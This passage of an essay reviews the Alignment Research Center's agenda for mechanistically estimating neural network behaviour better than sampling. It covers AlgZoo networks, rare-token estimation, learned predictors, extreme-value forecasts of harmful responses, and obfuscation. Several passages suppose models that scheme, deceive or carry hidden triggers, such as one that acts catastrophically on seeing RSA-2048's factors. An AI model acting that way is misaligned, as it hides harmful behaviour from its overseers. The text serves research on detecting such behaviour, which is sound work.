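Checking every region separately soon becomes impossible because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a much deeper network, listing the regions would take more bits than storing the weights and more computation than sampling.

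For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Its two estimates of the accuracy use different symmetries and take different amounts of compute. ARC added random noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over many noisy versions, so that a lucky guess wouldn't count as success. The estimates roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, but is less sure. The analysis also led to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy.

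The 432-parameter network has too many regions even for this, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable role. Neurons 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of their previous values, and neuron 4 becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
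| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Neuron 7 uses these two to calculate how far the latest number is below the largest so far. Neurons 6 and 1 do something similar, but each leaves out one of the earlier numbers. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. For example, if we leave out each of 3, 9 and 7 in turn, the maximum of the other two is 9, 7 and 9.

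ARC extended this idea to build a network by hand that calculates, for each of the ten numbers, the maximum of the other nine. Its accuracy is 99%, compared with 95.3% for the trained network, but it needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has only 16. The trained network must therefore do at least part of the job differently.

ARC couldn't turn this into an estimate competitive with sampling. It had explained only 5 of the 16 neurons, and most of the others have many more connections. It also hadn't matched most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. Its descriptions of the five are approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated neurons. These errors matter because we want to predict how often the network is wrong.

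Using the hand-built network's 99% accuracy as an estimate of the trained network's accuracy gives a figure 3.7 percentage points too high, and sampling does equally well with about 33 runs. The trained network needs only about 2,900 multiplications per run, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million multiplications and give a typical error of 0.2 points. A better explanation would have to do at least as well as sampling does with this little computation.

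ARC has challenged others to design a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network, and says success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be a major research breakthrough. It expects a solution to be mostly automatic and to combine the search for meaningful neurons with the symmetry methods it used on the smaller networks.

### Readers try to explain the network

Several readers of the *AlgZoo* post tried to explain the 432-parameter network and made progress in describing it. One reader found that the activity of four neurons closely follows a linear combination of the largest number so far, the second largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared, but acknowledged that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

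Another reader replaced every number except the two largest with zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that the other eight numbers interfere and cause its mistakes. The result also shows that a simplified description can leave out something the estimate depends on. A description of how the network handles only the two largest numbers would predict perfect accuracy, which is 4.7 points too high. About 20 runs of the real network would give an equally good estimate.

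The same reader found that the hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads the list, with the angle recording a position. A smaller correction indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second largest. Someone then asked whether this could be turned into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, noting that this would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. In response, the reader worked out which neurons stay active after each large input, which makes the remaining steps linear. This helps calculate the hidden state for a given pair of numbers, but it doesn't give the accuracy over random lists.

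ARC had not solved the problem by summer 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be "a huge milestone" and that ARC can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks". Christiano presumably means explanations found by a scalable method, since ARC had already analysed the two smaller networks by hand.

One commenter on *Returning to ARC* claimed to have met the challenge with a private tool. According to an AI-written summary of the tool, the network makes mistakes only when two numbers with consecutive ranks are too close together, and adding up these cases gives an accuracy of 0.953019, exactly the same as sampling. This exact match is a reason for doubt, because an independent sample would need more than 100 billion runs before we should expect agreement to six decimal places. The tool may have sorted the errors in the same sample it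 was compared against, which would not be a mechanistic estimate. The commenter had not published the code, so others couldn't easily check this.

### Rare outputs of language models

Real language models are much too large for this kind of analysis, but partial knowledge of their internal activity can still help with rare events. Wu and Hilton tested this on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token on random input. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words and fragments of Python code ending in a colon, with each token drawn independently.

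The test used 256 target tokens for nearly every combination of model and distribution, each with a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. These probabilities were measured with about 4.3 billion runs, while each method had a budget of roughly 65,536 runs. Plain sampling with that budget would usually estimate a token's probability as zero.

They tried two kinds of method. The first, importance sampling, favours inputs likely to produce the target token. One version used gradients to find which input tokens make the target more likely, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could also find combinations of tokens that together make the target more likely.

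The second kind extrapolates from the model's internal activity, without having to find any input that produces the target. The better version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), has three steps:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the last internal activity before the model scores the possible next tokens.
2. Split each record into two uncorrelated parts. One part lies along a single direction that is important for the target token, and the other contains everything else.
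3. Pair every first part with every second part, and calculate what share of the 4.3 billion combinations would produce the target.

The third step uses ARC's presumption of independence. It helps most when both parts contribute equally to the target. In a simple Gaussian model, detecting a one-in-a-billion event then takes about 32,000 runs. It takes about 100,000 runs if one part matters twice as much as the other, and a billion, the same as plain sampling, if only one part matters.

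The table gives the average loss of each method, where lower is better. The best constant guess stands in for plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation from a Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

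Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, and importance sampling beat extrapolation. QLD's loss was 32% lower than that of the constant guess on the one-layer model, but only 18% lower on the four-layer model. The random walk's advantage persisted on the larger models, perhaps because it can handle more complicated interactions between tokens.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to QLD, because it can reuse the same 65,536 runs for all 256 targets, while importance sampling needs new runs for each. But when Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, it improved and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. They concluded that the two parts of the activity are not independent enough.

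Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because finding an input that produces the rare output can be infeasible. For example, suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to scramble its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would fail. But we can easily estimate the probability by treating the hash as a random function.

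Newer work has improved the extrapolation methods. Parulekar and Liu break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be nine successive steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. They fit a distribution to the model's final internal activity and draw random points from it. They keep the points closest to producing the target token, move them at random without letting any drop back below the threshold, and repeat with a stricter threshold. They then multiply the shares that pass each threshold to estimate the event's probability.

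When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models in Wu and Hilton's benchmark and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's results didn't show this weakness because they adjusted the estimates before scoring them.

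The new method may find activity that no possible input could produce, a problem that importance sampling avoids. The benchmark's "true" probabilities are also unreliable for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate of its probability has a typical error of nearly 50%.

None of these methods gives a mechanistic estimate, because even QLD and the newer method learn what the model's activity looks like from sampled inputs, then assume it is similar on other inputs. The experiments are good evidence that using a trained model's internals can improve on plain sampling, but they don't show that anyone can deduce the answer from the weights. Hilton says ARC has since moved to theoretical work on simpler models, such as the random MLPs of the previous section.

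### Building the explanation during training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to build the advice while the network is learning, as in the "train and explain" version of the MSP. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to detect each new piece of structure as it appears in the weights, turn it into advice, and use the advice to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic.

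If random networks are the base case of a proof by induction, updating the advice after each training step would be the inductive step. In one form of the compression approach, the advice would describe a more structured distribution, from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a network might first scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse. The advice would then need to describe the scrambled result instead of the weights.

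The most developed example is a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, and gradient descent trains the second. Cumulant propagation may fail here because the trained weights can make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center instead approximates the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The advice is a set of tables of the polynomial's coefficients.

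This advice is easy to update as training changes the second-layer weights. Each coefficient is a sum over the hidden neurons, and each neuron's contribution is proportional to its second-layer weight. ARC calculates that the tables fit within the permitted advice length as long as the sampling budget is smaller than the number of hidden neurons.

The estimator then has to compute the average output from the coefficients. The cumulants it needs are infinite sums of products of the tables. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate these sums by brute force. For a layer that is merely large, ARC needed a faster method and reported only partial progress in 2025. Even a full solution would cover only a narrow case, because real networks usually have many more layers, all of which are trained.

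Christiano describes the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so if gradient descent can train a network, it can also learn the explanation. He thinks the second is much riskier, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

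### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, objects that some of what a language model learns has no explanation inside the model. It predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because those words appear together in its training data. An explanation must take such facts as given, but it is unclear which others it may take as given. If we accept "Obama follows Barack" without further explanation, we might also accept "the model behaves well when we ask it to", even when the model is deceptive.

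Matolcsi also doubts that a search for explanations would use its limited capacity on the right things. One reply is that ordinary training already solves a similar problem, since it determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives from general rules. Matolcsi answers that training only has to keep what improves performance. ARC's search would also have to explain any scheming by the model, even if the scheming didn't affect the model's performance, without wasting capacity on countless irrelevant details.

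Hilton agreed that the plan was extremely ambitious but still thought it was a promising target. He thought ARC's work was best justified by an intermediate goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments that clearly applies to neural networks. He expected such a theory to be useful even if the larger plan changed. Matolcsi replied that even this goal would require dealing with facts learned from data. After more thought, Hilton largely conceded the point, because any realistic model with alignment problems will have learned from real data. He still wanted to work mainly on explanations first, because he expected the problem of learned facts to be easier to state once there was a theory of explanation.

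Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026, saying that ARC no longer accepts unexplained facts about a pure computation, only about data from the outside world. For example, ARC once thought an explanation might have to take the value of a queen in chess as given. It now thinks an estimator should be able to use the rules and the players' networks to deduce how much losing a queen reduces the chance of winning, and to do this more accurately than by playing the games.

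For real data, ARC would learn simple facts from samples and then deduce their consequences. Suppose we have T samples from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and want to estimate the average of ReLU(x). If the true mean is 0, averaging ReLU(x) over the samples gives a mean squared error of 0.341/T. If we instead use the samples only to estimate the mean, then calculate the average of ReLU(x) from the formula in the previous section, the error falls to about 0.25/T. This works because we know the form of the distribution, but we don't know it for the text that people send to a chatbot.

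Christiano also thinks ARC no longer needs to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. A trillion-parameter network would have one explanation of about the same size, covering everything it had learned. The estimator would handle the remaining unstructured details by running longer on each question. This answers Matolcsi's worry about capacity if such explanations exist and training can find them, but it makes the first stage of the plan harder. ARC would still have to choose which facts about the outside world to learn.

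Matolcsi did not respond to Christiano's update in detail because he no longer followed the work closely enough. The new position makes failure easier to recognise. The AlgZoo networks have a known input distribution and use no data from the outside world, so if ARC fails to explain the networks, it can't blame unexplained facts about the world. Christiano thinks that if the agenda is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

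## Can one beat sampling without understanding?

Estimating the 432-parameter network's accuracy better than sampling could with the same compute would not be enough to show that someone understands the network, because there are several ways to beat sampling without explaining how the network works.

### Better ways to sample

Sampling with N independent random inputs has an MSE of σ²/N, but we can often do better by correcting for an unlucky sample. One standard method uses a control variate, a quantity that is correlated with the output and has a known average. Take a network whose output is ReLU(x) for a single standard Gaussian input x. Plain sampling has an MSE of 0.341/N. The true average of x is 0, so if the sampled x's average 0.1, the sampled outputs are probably too high as well. If we subtract half the average of the sampled x's from the estimate, the MSE falls to 0.091/N. In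 general, the best correction of this kind multiplies the MSE by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the output and the control variate, here 0.86.

This is almost four times better than plain sampling, and the person doing it never looks inside the network. They can learn from the sample that half is the right amount to subtract. But the estimate relies on the untested inputs resembling the tested ones.

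Gains this large are harder to get on deep networks without looking inside them. In Phase 1 of ARC's contest, according to jamesrahenry, simple control variates reduced the error on the 32-layer networks by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.2. One team used the activity of the sixth layer, whose average it calculated from the weights, and reduced the error by a factor of 2.39. It estimated that a perfect control variate at the second-to-last layer would reduce the error by a factor of 110. Importance sampling also works best with knowledge of the network's internals, as it did for the ten-bit network.

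A commenter on *Competing with sampling*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggested replacing "random sampling" with "simple Monte Carlo" throughout, because many sampling methods are more accurate than the simplest one. ARC replied that it expects mechanistic estimates to beat all of them. Sophisticated sampling methods are more accurate because they exploit structure in the function, and a mechanistic estimator can exploit the same structure.

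ARC also gave an argument that this almost follows from the matching sampling principle (MSP):

1. Take any sampling method that is right on average, and write its estimate as Est(M_θ, r), where M_θ is the network and r is the random bits that the method uses.
2. Treat the whole method as a new network, M′_θ(r) = Est(M_θ, r), with r as its random input. Its average output is the quantity we want.
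3. Apply the MSP to M′. There must then be a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long as one run of the sampling method and has no more error.

ARC said the argument isn't perfectly tight, probably because it needs one estimator that works at every sample size. The argument also assumes the MSP, which is a conjecture. If the argument holds, simple Monte Carlo isn't an unusually weak baseline, but someone could still beat it without understanding the network.

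The commenter replied that removing randomness is usually a good idea, but that the improvement comes from using structure, whether or not the method samples. This seems right, and ARC's reply relies on it. But the structure can be as trivial as the inputs averaging zero.

### Inputs without randomness

*Competing with sampling* also claims that an estimator can do worse than sampling only if its advice leaves out some structure. It cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Worse Than Random* (2008), which argues that if adding randomness improves a system, the system must have been doing worse than random before. Anyone who can see why, Yudkowsky argues, should be able to build a better system without randomness. In one of his examples, a search that moves ahead in regular steps does better than random guesses.

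The essay *The Power of Noise* sides with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued against Yudkowsky that randomness can be useful. One reason is that someone who knew which 10,000 inputs we planned to use could train a network to behave well on those and badly on 1% of the rest. We would then estimate a failure rate of zero, whereas 10,000 fresh random inputs would give an estimate close to 1%.

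Yudkowsky also points out that the "random" numbers in most programs are pseudorandom, meaning that a fixed rule generates them. If the rule starts from the same seed every time, a sampling program tests the same inputs and returns the same answer on every run. The program is then deterministic, but it still generalises from the inputs it tested to the ones it didn't.

Some Phase 1 entrants used a fixed set of inputs instead of pseudorandom ones. Several teams independently chose the same 66,048 directions, which are spaced very evenly and based on a mathematical construction called a Kerdock design. Doubling an input to the contest's networks doubles the output, so they could account for the length of the inputs exactly and only had to average over directions. jamesrahenry reports that in one team's tests, independent random inputs had 2.36 times the MSE of a nearly complete version of this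 set. The set is the same for every network, so it contains no information about any particular one.

This kind of improvement has a limit. According to jamesrahenry, the entrant kaileh57 proved that for infinitely wide random networks with 32 layers, no fixed set of 66,048 inputs could do more than about 0.02% better, as long as no output counts negatively in the average. Further improvement has to come from elsewhere, such as the network's weights. The size of an improvement is therefore useful evidence of where it came from. A factor of two might come from spacing the inputs well, but 504aldo's analytic entry in Phase 2, on wider and shallower networks, beat ordinary sampling by a factor of at least 150.

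ARC's rule of thumb is that an estimator is deductive if it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, though ARC acknowledges that this isn't entirely correct. Averaging over the Kerdock inputs is an exception, because it avoids both kinds of sampling but still generalises from cases. Winer allows an exception in the other direction, a mechanistic estimator that chooses at random which parts of a network to examine.

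### Predictors trained on other networks

One could also beat sampling by studying many networks in advance. We could measure their average outputs by brute force, then train a model to predict a network's average output from its weights. Training might take an enormous amount of compute, but predicting the average for a new network could take very little.

For some questions, we could beat sampling without reading the weights. Suppose that networks trained in the same way from different random seeds have an average accuracy of 95%, and that each typically differs from this by 1 percentage point. Guessing 95% for a new network would then be as accurate as running it on about 475 random inputs. The precaution in *AlgZoo* of averaging the error over several seeds wouldn't help, because the guess has a low average error across seeds.

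When a reader asked ARC for a contest on trained networks, Hilton replied that one would be hard to design, partly because entrants could spend a lot of compute fitting predictors once the organisers had fixed how to train the networks. Mechanistic methods would then find it much harder to compete. Another commenter had already trained a transformer to extract strings that a small MLP had memorised. The transformer was faster than sampling, though slower than a search that uses gradients. The commenter thought such predictors could win unless the contest required very precise numbers.

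The evidence from random networks is less favourable to learned predictors. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes a Phase 1 entry trained on about 500,000 random networks. The entry passes estimates of the means, covariances and some third-order cumulants from layer to layer, with learned corrections, and never runs the network it is predicting. The learned corrections reduced its error by a factor of 4.8, but its score was still about three times worse than that of ordinary sampling.

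Pepper designed the entry around an attention mechanism meant to learn to correct the estimates. In the forum post *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, he reports that removing the mechanism changed the predictions only in the fifth significant figure, although it had used 61% of the compute. We can't tell from a good score why a predictor works, even if we designed it.

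Much simpler corrections can also help. jamesrahenry reports that the participant pscamillo multiplied the estimates from covariance propagation by 0.9921, a number fitted to other networks. This reduced the MSE about threefold and matched the accuracy of full third-order cumulant propagation with a five-hundredth of the compute. Nobody has derived the number from theory. Someone who uses it knows that covariance propagation is biased at this depth but doesn't know why it is biased.

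The main version of the MSP is partly protected against learned predictors because it must hold for every choice of weights. A predictor fitted to one kind of network would probably fail on a very different kind. The "train and explain" version is more vulnerable because its error bound is an average over training runs. Any practical test that draws its networks from a known distribution is also more vulnerable.

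Predictors may not need access to the network. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, asked entrants to predict whether an AI system had answered a question correctly, and scored them on unreleased responses. An entrant could do well by learning which questions are hard and which systems are strong, without knowing anything about how the systems work.

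### Extrapolating from the worst cases

We can also extrapolate from the near misses in a small sample, as Jones and colleagues do in their forecasts of rare failures. They start with p, the probability that a particular query gets a bad response. Most queries have a very small p, and the danger usually comes from the few with the largest. They convert each p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

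log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in their sample and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. On this line, the exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. We therefore expect a p of about 0.002 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 0.017 for the worst in 100,000.

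They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, which matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

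The comparison with plain sampling is clearest for forecasts of a frequency. Jones and colleagues estimated the fraction of queries with p above some threshold, using only samples in which no query reached it. Plain sampling would give an estimate of zero every time, while their forecasts were off by an average factor of about six or seven, which is easily better by a measure of relative error.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because this takes a single run per query. In a smaller test on whole responses, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed one half.

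None of this requires knowing why a query gets a bad response. Two models could respond identically to every query in the sample even if one of the models had a hidden trigger that appears in one query in 50,000. Their forecasts would be the same, but could be badly wrong for the model with the trigger. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't.

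### How much depends on the word "mechanistic"

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) excludes all these methods by requiring the estimate to be mechanistic. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer rules out generalising from observed behaviour, even through indirect sampling. For example, if we calculate a description of a layer's activity from the weights, we still may not draw 100 samples from it and assume they are representative.

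The MSP would be trivial without this condition, because sampling always matches itself. ARC has no formal definition of the condition, but in *Competing with sampling* it says its opinions about what counts are strong enough to make the statement "formal enough to guide our research". Hilton and colleagues still put the word in quotation marks in December 2026.

Winer has suggested a more positive description, in which a mechanistic method breaks a large and possibly dangerous object into pieces that "can't conspire against you". The pieces should be simple and independent of one another. Examining neurons one at a time wouldn't be enough, because a network's deception could lie in how its neurons interact. Winer suspects that this property is much weaker than the rule against generalising from samples, but it at least indicates what to look for.

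The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awards most of the prize money in its contest by a score that measures only accuracy and compute. That score can't identify understanding, so ARC uses its own judgement to award the remaining prizes, $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC will choose the method that most improves its understanding of the problem. It is most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in those that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants, except for clever sampling methods that depend on an interesting observation about structure.

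Many of the best methods are hard to classify. 504aldo's entry is mostly a deduction from the weights, but it also uses one number per layer fitted to eight other networks. Team Puffi's improved sampling method mostly samples, but it uses an analysis of the first nine layers as a correction. We can't always classify a method by its calculations either. Winer's two estimates for the Liouville function evaluate it at the same numbers and differ only in what they divide the total by.

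So the test relies on the condition that a method be mechanistic for much of what the score was meant to establish. The score was attractive because anyone can measure it, but people have to decide which methods are eligible. The score is still important because even an uninformed guess, such as estimating 10% accuracy on AlgZoo's ten-number task, can be mechanistic, and only a comparison with sampling shows how little it explains. The two requirements together are demanding, but the test can't be fully objective while one of them depends on judgement.

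### Whether harder questions could replace the condition

We might replace the condition with a requirement for accurate answers to many questions, on many input distributions and on modified versions of the network. Some of the methods above would fail this test. A learned predictor is likely to fail on networks unlike those in its training data. A fixed set of inputs fails if someone trains the network to behave well on exactly those inputs, and extrapolation fails if someone adds a rare trigger that ordinary queries never come close to activating.

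We can repeat fresh random sampling for any question, distribution or modified network, so it still passes the test. Because the test requires only matching sampling, adding questions cannot exclude sampling itself.

A test can't always require strictly better results than sampling, because the counterexample to ARC's stronger conjecture shows that beating sampling isn't always possible. Even where it is possible, the requirement wouldn't always separate deduction from generalisation. For smooth functions of a few variables, evaluating the function at evenly spaced inputs already gives the finite total error that ARC asked for, because the squared error falls almost as fast as 1/N².

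It might be better to ask questions that sampling can't feasibly answer. Suppose we take 1,000 networks and give half of them a trigger that activates on one input in a billion. Running each network on 10,000 random inputs would almost certainly reveal none of the triggers. Anyone who could reliably say which networks had one must have learned something from the weights. This test doesn't require a definition of "mechanistic", and it is close to the safety problem that ARC wants to solve.

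But passing the test doesn't show whether a method uses deduction or pattern recognition. Someone could train a detector on thousands of networks with similar triggers, and it might learn to spot a trace left in the weights by the way we added the triggers. It could then miss a trigger that arose in some other way. We could vary the triggers, but only among the kinds we have thought of. ARC worries about models that hide their behaviour in ways nobody has anticipated, so it has good reason to want a condition on the method as well as on its results.

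Broader tests would still be a clear improvement on a single average. They would exclude most cheap tricks and leave fewer cases to judgement.

### Explanations that nobody can read

A mechanistic estimate that beats sampling might still not amount to understanding. The advice may be as long and unreadable as the weights. In that case, we would have two huge unreadable files instead of one, and a program that computes an accurate estimate from them. If understanding is something that people have, it is hard to see who would understand the network.

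ARC replies that an algorithm can still use the advice to answer questions that we can't answer by running the network. Christiano adds that interpretability researchers often explain a behaviour only up to the point where "a bunch of messy and complicated stuff happens", and they can't tell whether the important part is in the mess. An algorithm that handled the mess reliably would let them see whether their explanation of the rest was enough.

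This is a good answer for anyone who mainly wants to know whether a network is safe. It is less convincing as an account of understanding, because it substitutes what we can compute for what we know. But people could understand the estimator without being able to read the advice, since the two are separate. ARC seems to want this, since under its prize guidelines it welcomes AI-written code only if people can decipher it.

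To trust the estimator, people would need to understand why it works and when it fails. We can check an estimate of a common event's probability by sampling, but not an estimate that a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹². The estimator doesn't verify the advice it is given, so if the advice left out a trigger, the estimate could be far too low without any sign of the error.

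## Can one understand without beating sampling?

Some systems follow rules simple enough to memorise, but nobody knows a faster way to find out what they will do than to run them. If knowing the rules counts as understanding, the sampling test may be too strict.

### Rules without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram found many examples among cellular automata. The simplest are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all update at once. Under Rule 30, a cell's new value is the XOR of its left neighbour's value with the OR of its own value and its right neighbour's. Starting from a row with a single 1, this rule produces a pattern whose middle column has no obvious regularity. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than following every step. He suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible, and in 2019 he offered a prize for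 settling a version of the question.

In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea to define weak emergence. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from its parts and their rules, but we can derive it only by simulating the system. In the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, one pattern of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle down, and people learned this by running it.

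Someone who knows Rule 30 by heart knows its whole mechanism, so it would be odd to say that they don't understand it because they can't skip steps. But the sampling test requires them to estimate averages over many inputs, not to skip steps, and averages can be easy to estimate even when every single outcome is hard to predict.

Suppose each cell in the starting row is a fair coin flip. After t steps, a cell's value is the XOR of the starting cell t places to its left and a bit that depends only on cells further right. The XOR of a fair coin flip and any independent bit is also a fair coin flip, so at every step each cell is 1 exactly half the time. This argument gives the average without updating any cells, whereas computing one cell's value after 1,000 steps by following the rule takes a million updates.

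Averages aren't always this easy to estimate. In the Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. If each cell starts alive with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the expected fraction alive one step later is exactly 140/512, or about 27%. If we keep treating the cells as independent at later steps, the estimate settles at about 37%, but in simulations the fraction settles at about 3%. The estimate is wrong because neighbouring cells soon stop being independent. A few runs on a large board would give a far better estimate than the rules combined with the presumption of independence.

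ARC would say this person's understanding is incomplete, and that seems right in this case. They know how one cell updates, but they don't know which patterns survive and which destroy each other, and the long-run average depends on that.

### Hash functions

Cryptographers design hash functions to have no shortcuts. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits, and its full design is usually public. *Hash functions and Cryptographic Competitions* (Rechberger, 2024) lists the desired properties of a hash function, including that it behaves like a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns an independent, uniformly random output for each new input.

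Knowing the design supports the estimate that each output bit is 1 half the time, though it doesn't let anyone predict a particular output without running the function. If the function behaves like a random one, the true fraction over all 256-bit inputs differs from 1/2 by only about 2⁻¹²⁹, so this estimate beats sampling with any feasible number of runs. We can also estimate that the first 30 bits are all 0 for about one in a billion inputs, a rate that would take billions of runs to measure by sampling.

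Someone who had never heard of hash functions might also guess 1/2. A cryptographer has better reasons for the same guess, knowing that the design mixes the input thoroughly and that other experts have looked for a bias without finding one. The sampling test scores only the number, so it can't distinguish the two on this question.

An estimator can pass the test on a function even where there is nothing more to understand. Suppose we fix all but ten of the input bits and ask how often the first output bit is 1. There are 1,024 possible inputs, and the answer will typically differ from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, purely by chance. As in ARC's example of a circuit that depends on only 10 bits, an estimator can beat sampling by checking as many inputs as it has time for and guessing 1/2 for the rest. So irreducibility isn't a problem for the test as long as the part we can't predict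 behaves like unbiased noise.

Selection can remove that safeguard. Many hash functions take a key, an extra input that chooses one version of the function. If someone tried a million keys and kept the one with the most extreme average over those 1,024 inputs, that average would typically be about 8 percentage points from 50%. A person who knew the design perfectly but not how the key was chosen would still guess 50%. Training also selects a network from a vast number of possibilities, so knowing how the network calculates may not be enough without knowing what training selected for.

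### Scrambled programs

Inspecting a finished program may reveal very little if someone has deliberately scrambled, or obfuscated, its code. Most cryptographers believe code can be scrambled so that, if two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody with realistic computing power could tell which one a scrambled copy came from.

Winer writes in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the code reveals nothing beyond the program's behaviour. This is a little too strong, because cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program. But the weaker guarantee is enough to make analysis difficult. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, give the possibility of scrambled models as one reason theorists have struggled to analyse what happens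 inside AI systems.

Suppose an engineer writes a program that returns 1 on 49% of inputs for a simple reason, then scrambles the code without changing its behaviour. The engineer can calculate the 49% from the original. Someone with only the scrambled copy could estimate it by running the program 10,000 times, but might learn nothing useful from reading the code. Only the person who knows how the scrambled copy was made has an explanation for the 49%.

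This need not refute the main version of the matching sampling principle, which requires only that good advice exist, and the engineer's original program could serve as advice. The advice is hard to find afterwards, which is one reason ARC wants to build it during training, as in the "train and explain" version. Winer thinks that using a model's finished weights to recover everything it has learned would be completely infeasible, but that recording it during training probably would not be. The estimator would then have access to everything the model has learned, including scientific facts no human has discovered.

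This reply makes ARC's method hard to apply to existing models. In a footnote to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi imagines an AI company that now only adapts a model it built in 2024, so ARC would have missed the start of training. Matolcsi believed ARC accepted that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model.

Obfuscation is a worst case, however. Ordinary training isn't designed to obfuscate, and researchers have recovered at least part of the structure of networks such as GPT-2 from their finished weights. The argument rules out a method that works on all finished weights, but not one that works on the networks people actually train.

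It can also be possible to understand a program without being able to find an input that triggers it, because finding one requires solving a hard problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* mentions a model that behaves catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. If the check were written in readable code, anyone could see what it does, but they couldn't produce an input that passes it. ARC wants to be able to train such behaviour away without first finding the factors.

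### Coincidences without a reason

Obfuscation hides a reason that exists, but a deeper objection is that some facts about a network may have no reason at all. If so, someone could know everything there is to explain about the network and still do worse than sampling.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its belief that this doesn't happen on the no-coincidence principle, which it takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. By this principle, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, we would expect someone to find out why. Eric Neyman's 2025 paper for ARC, *A computational no-coincidence principle*, turns the principle into a precise conjecture about circuits.

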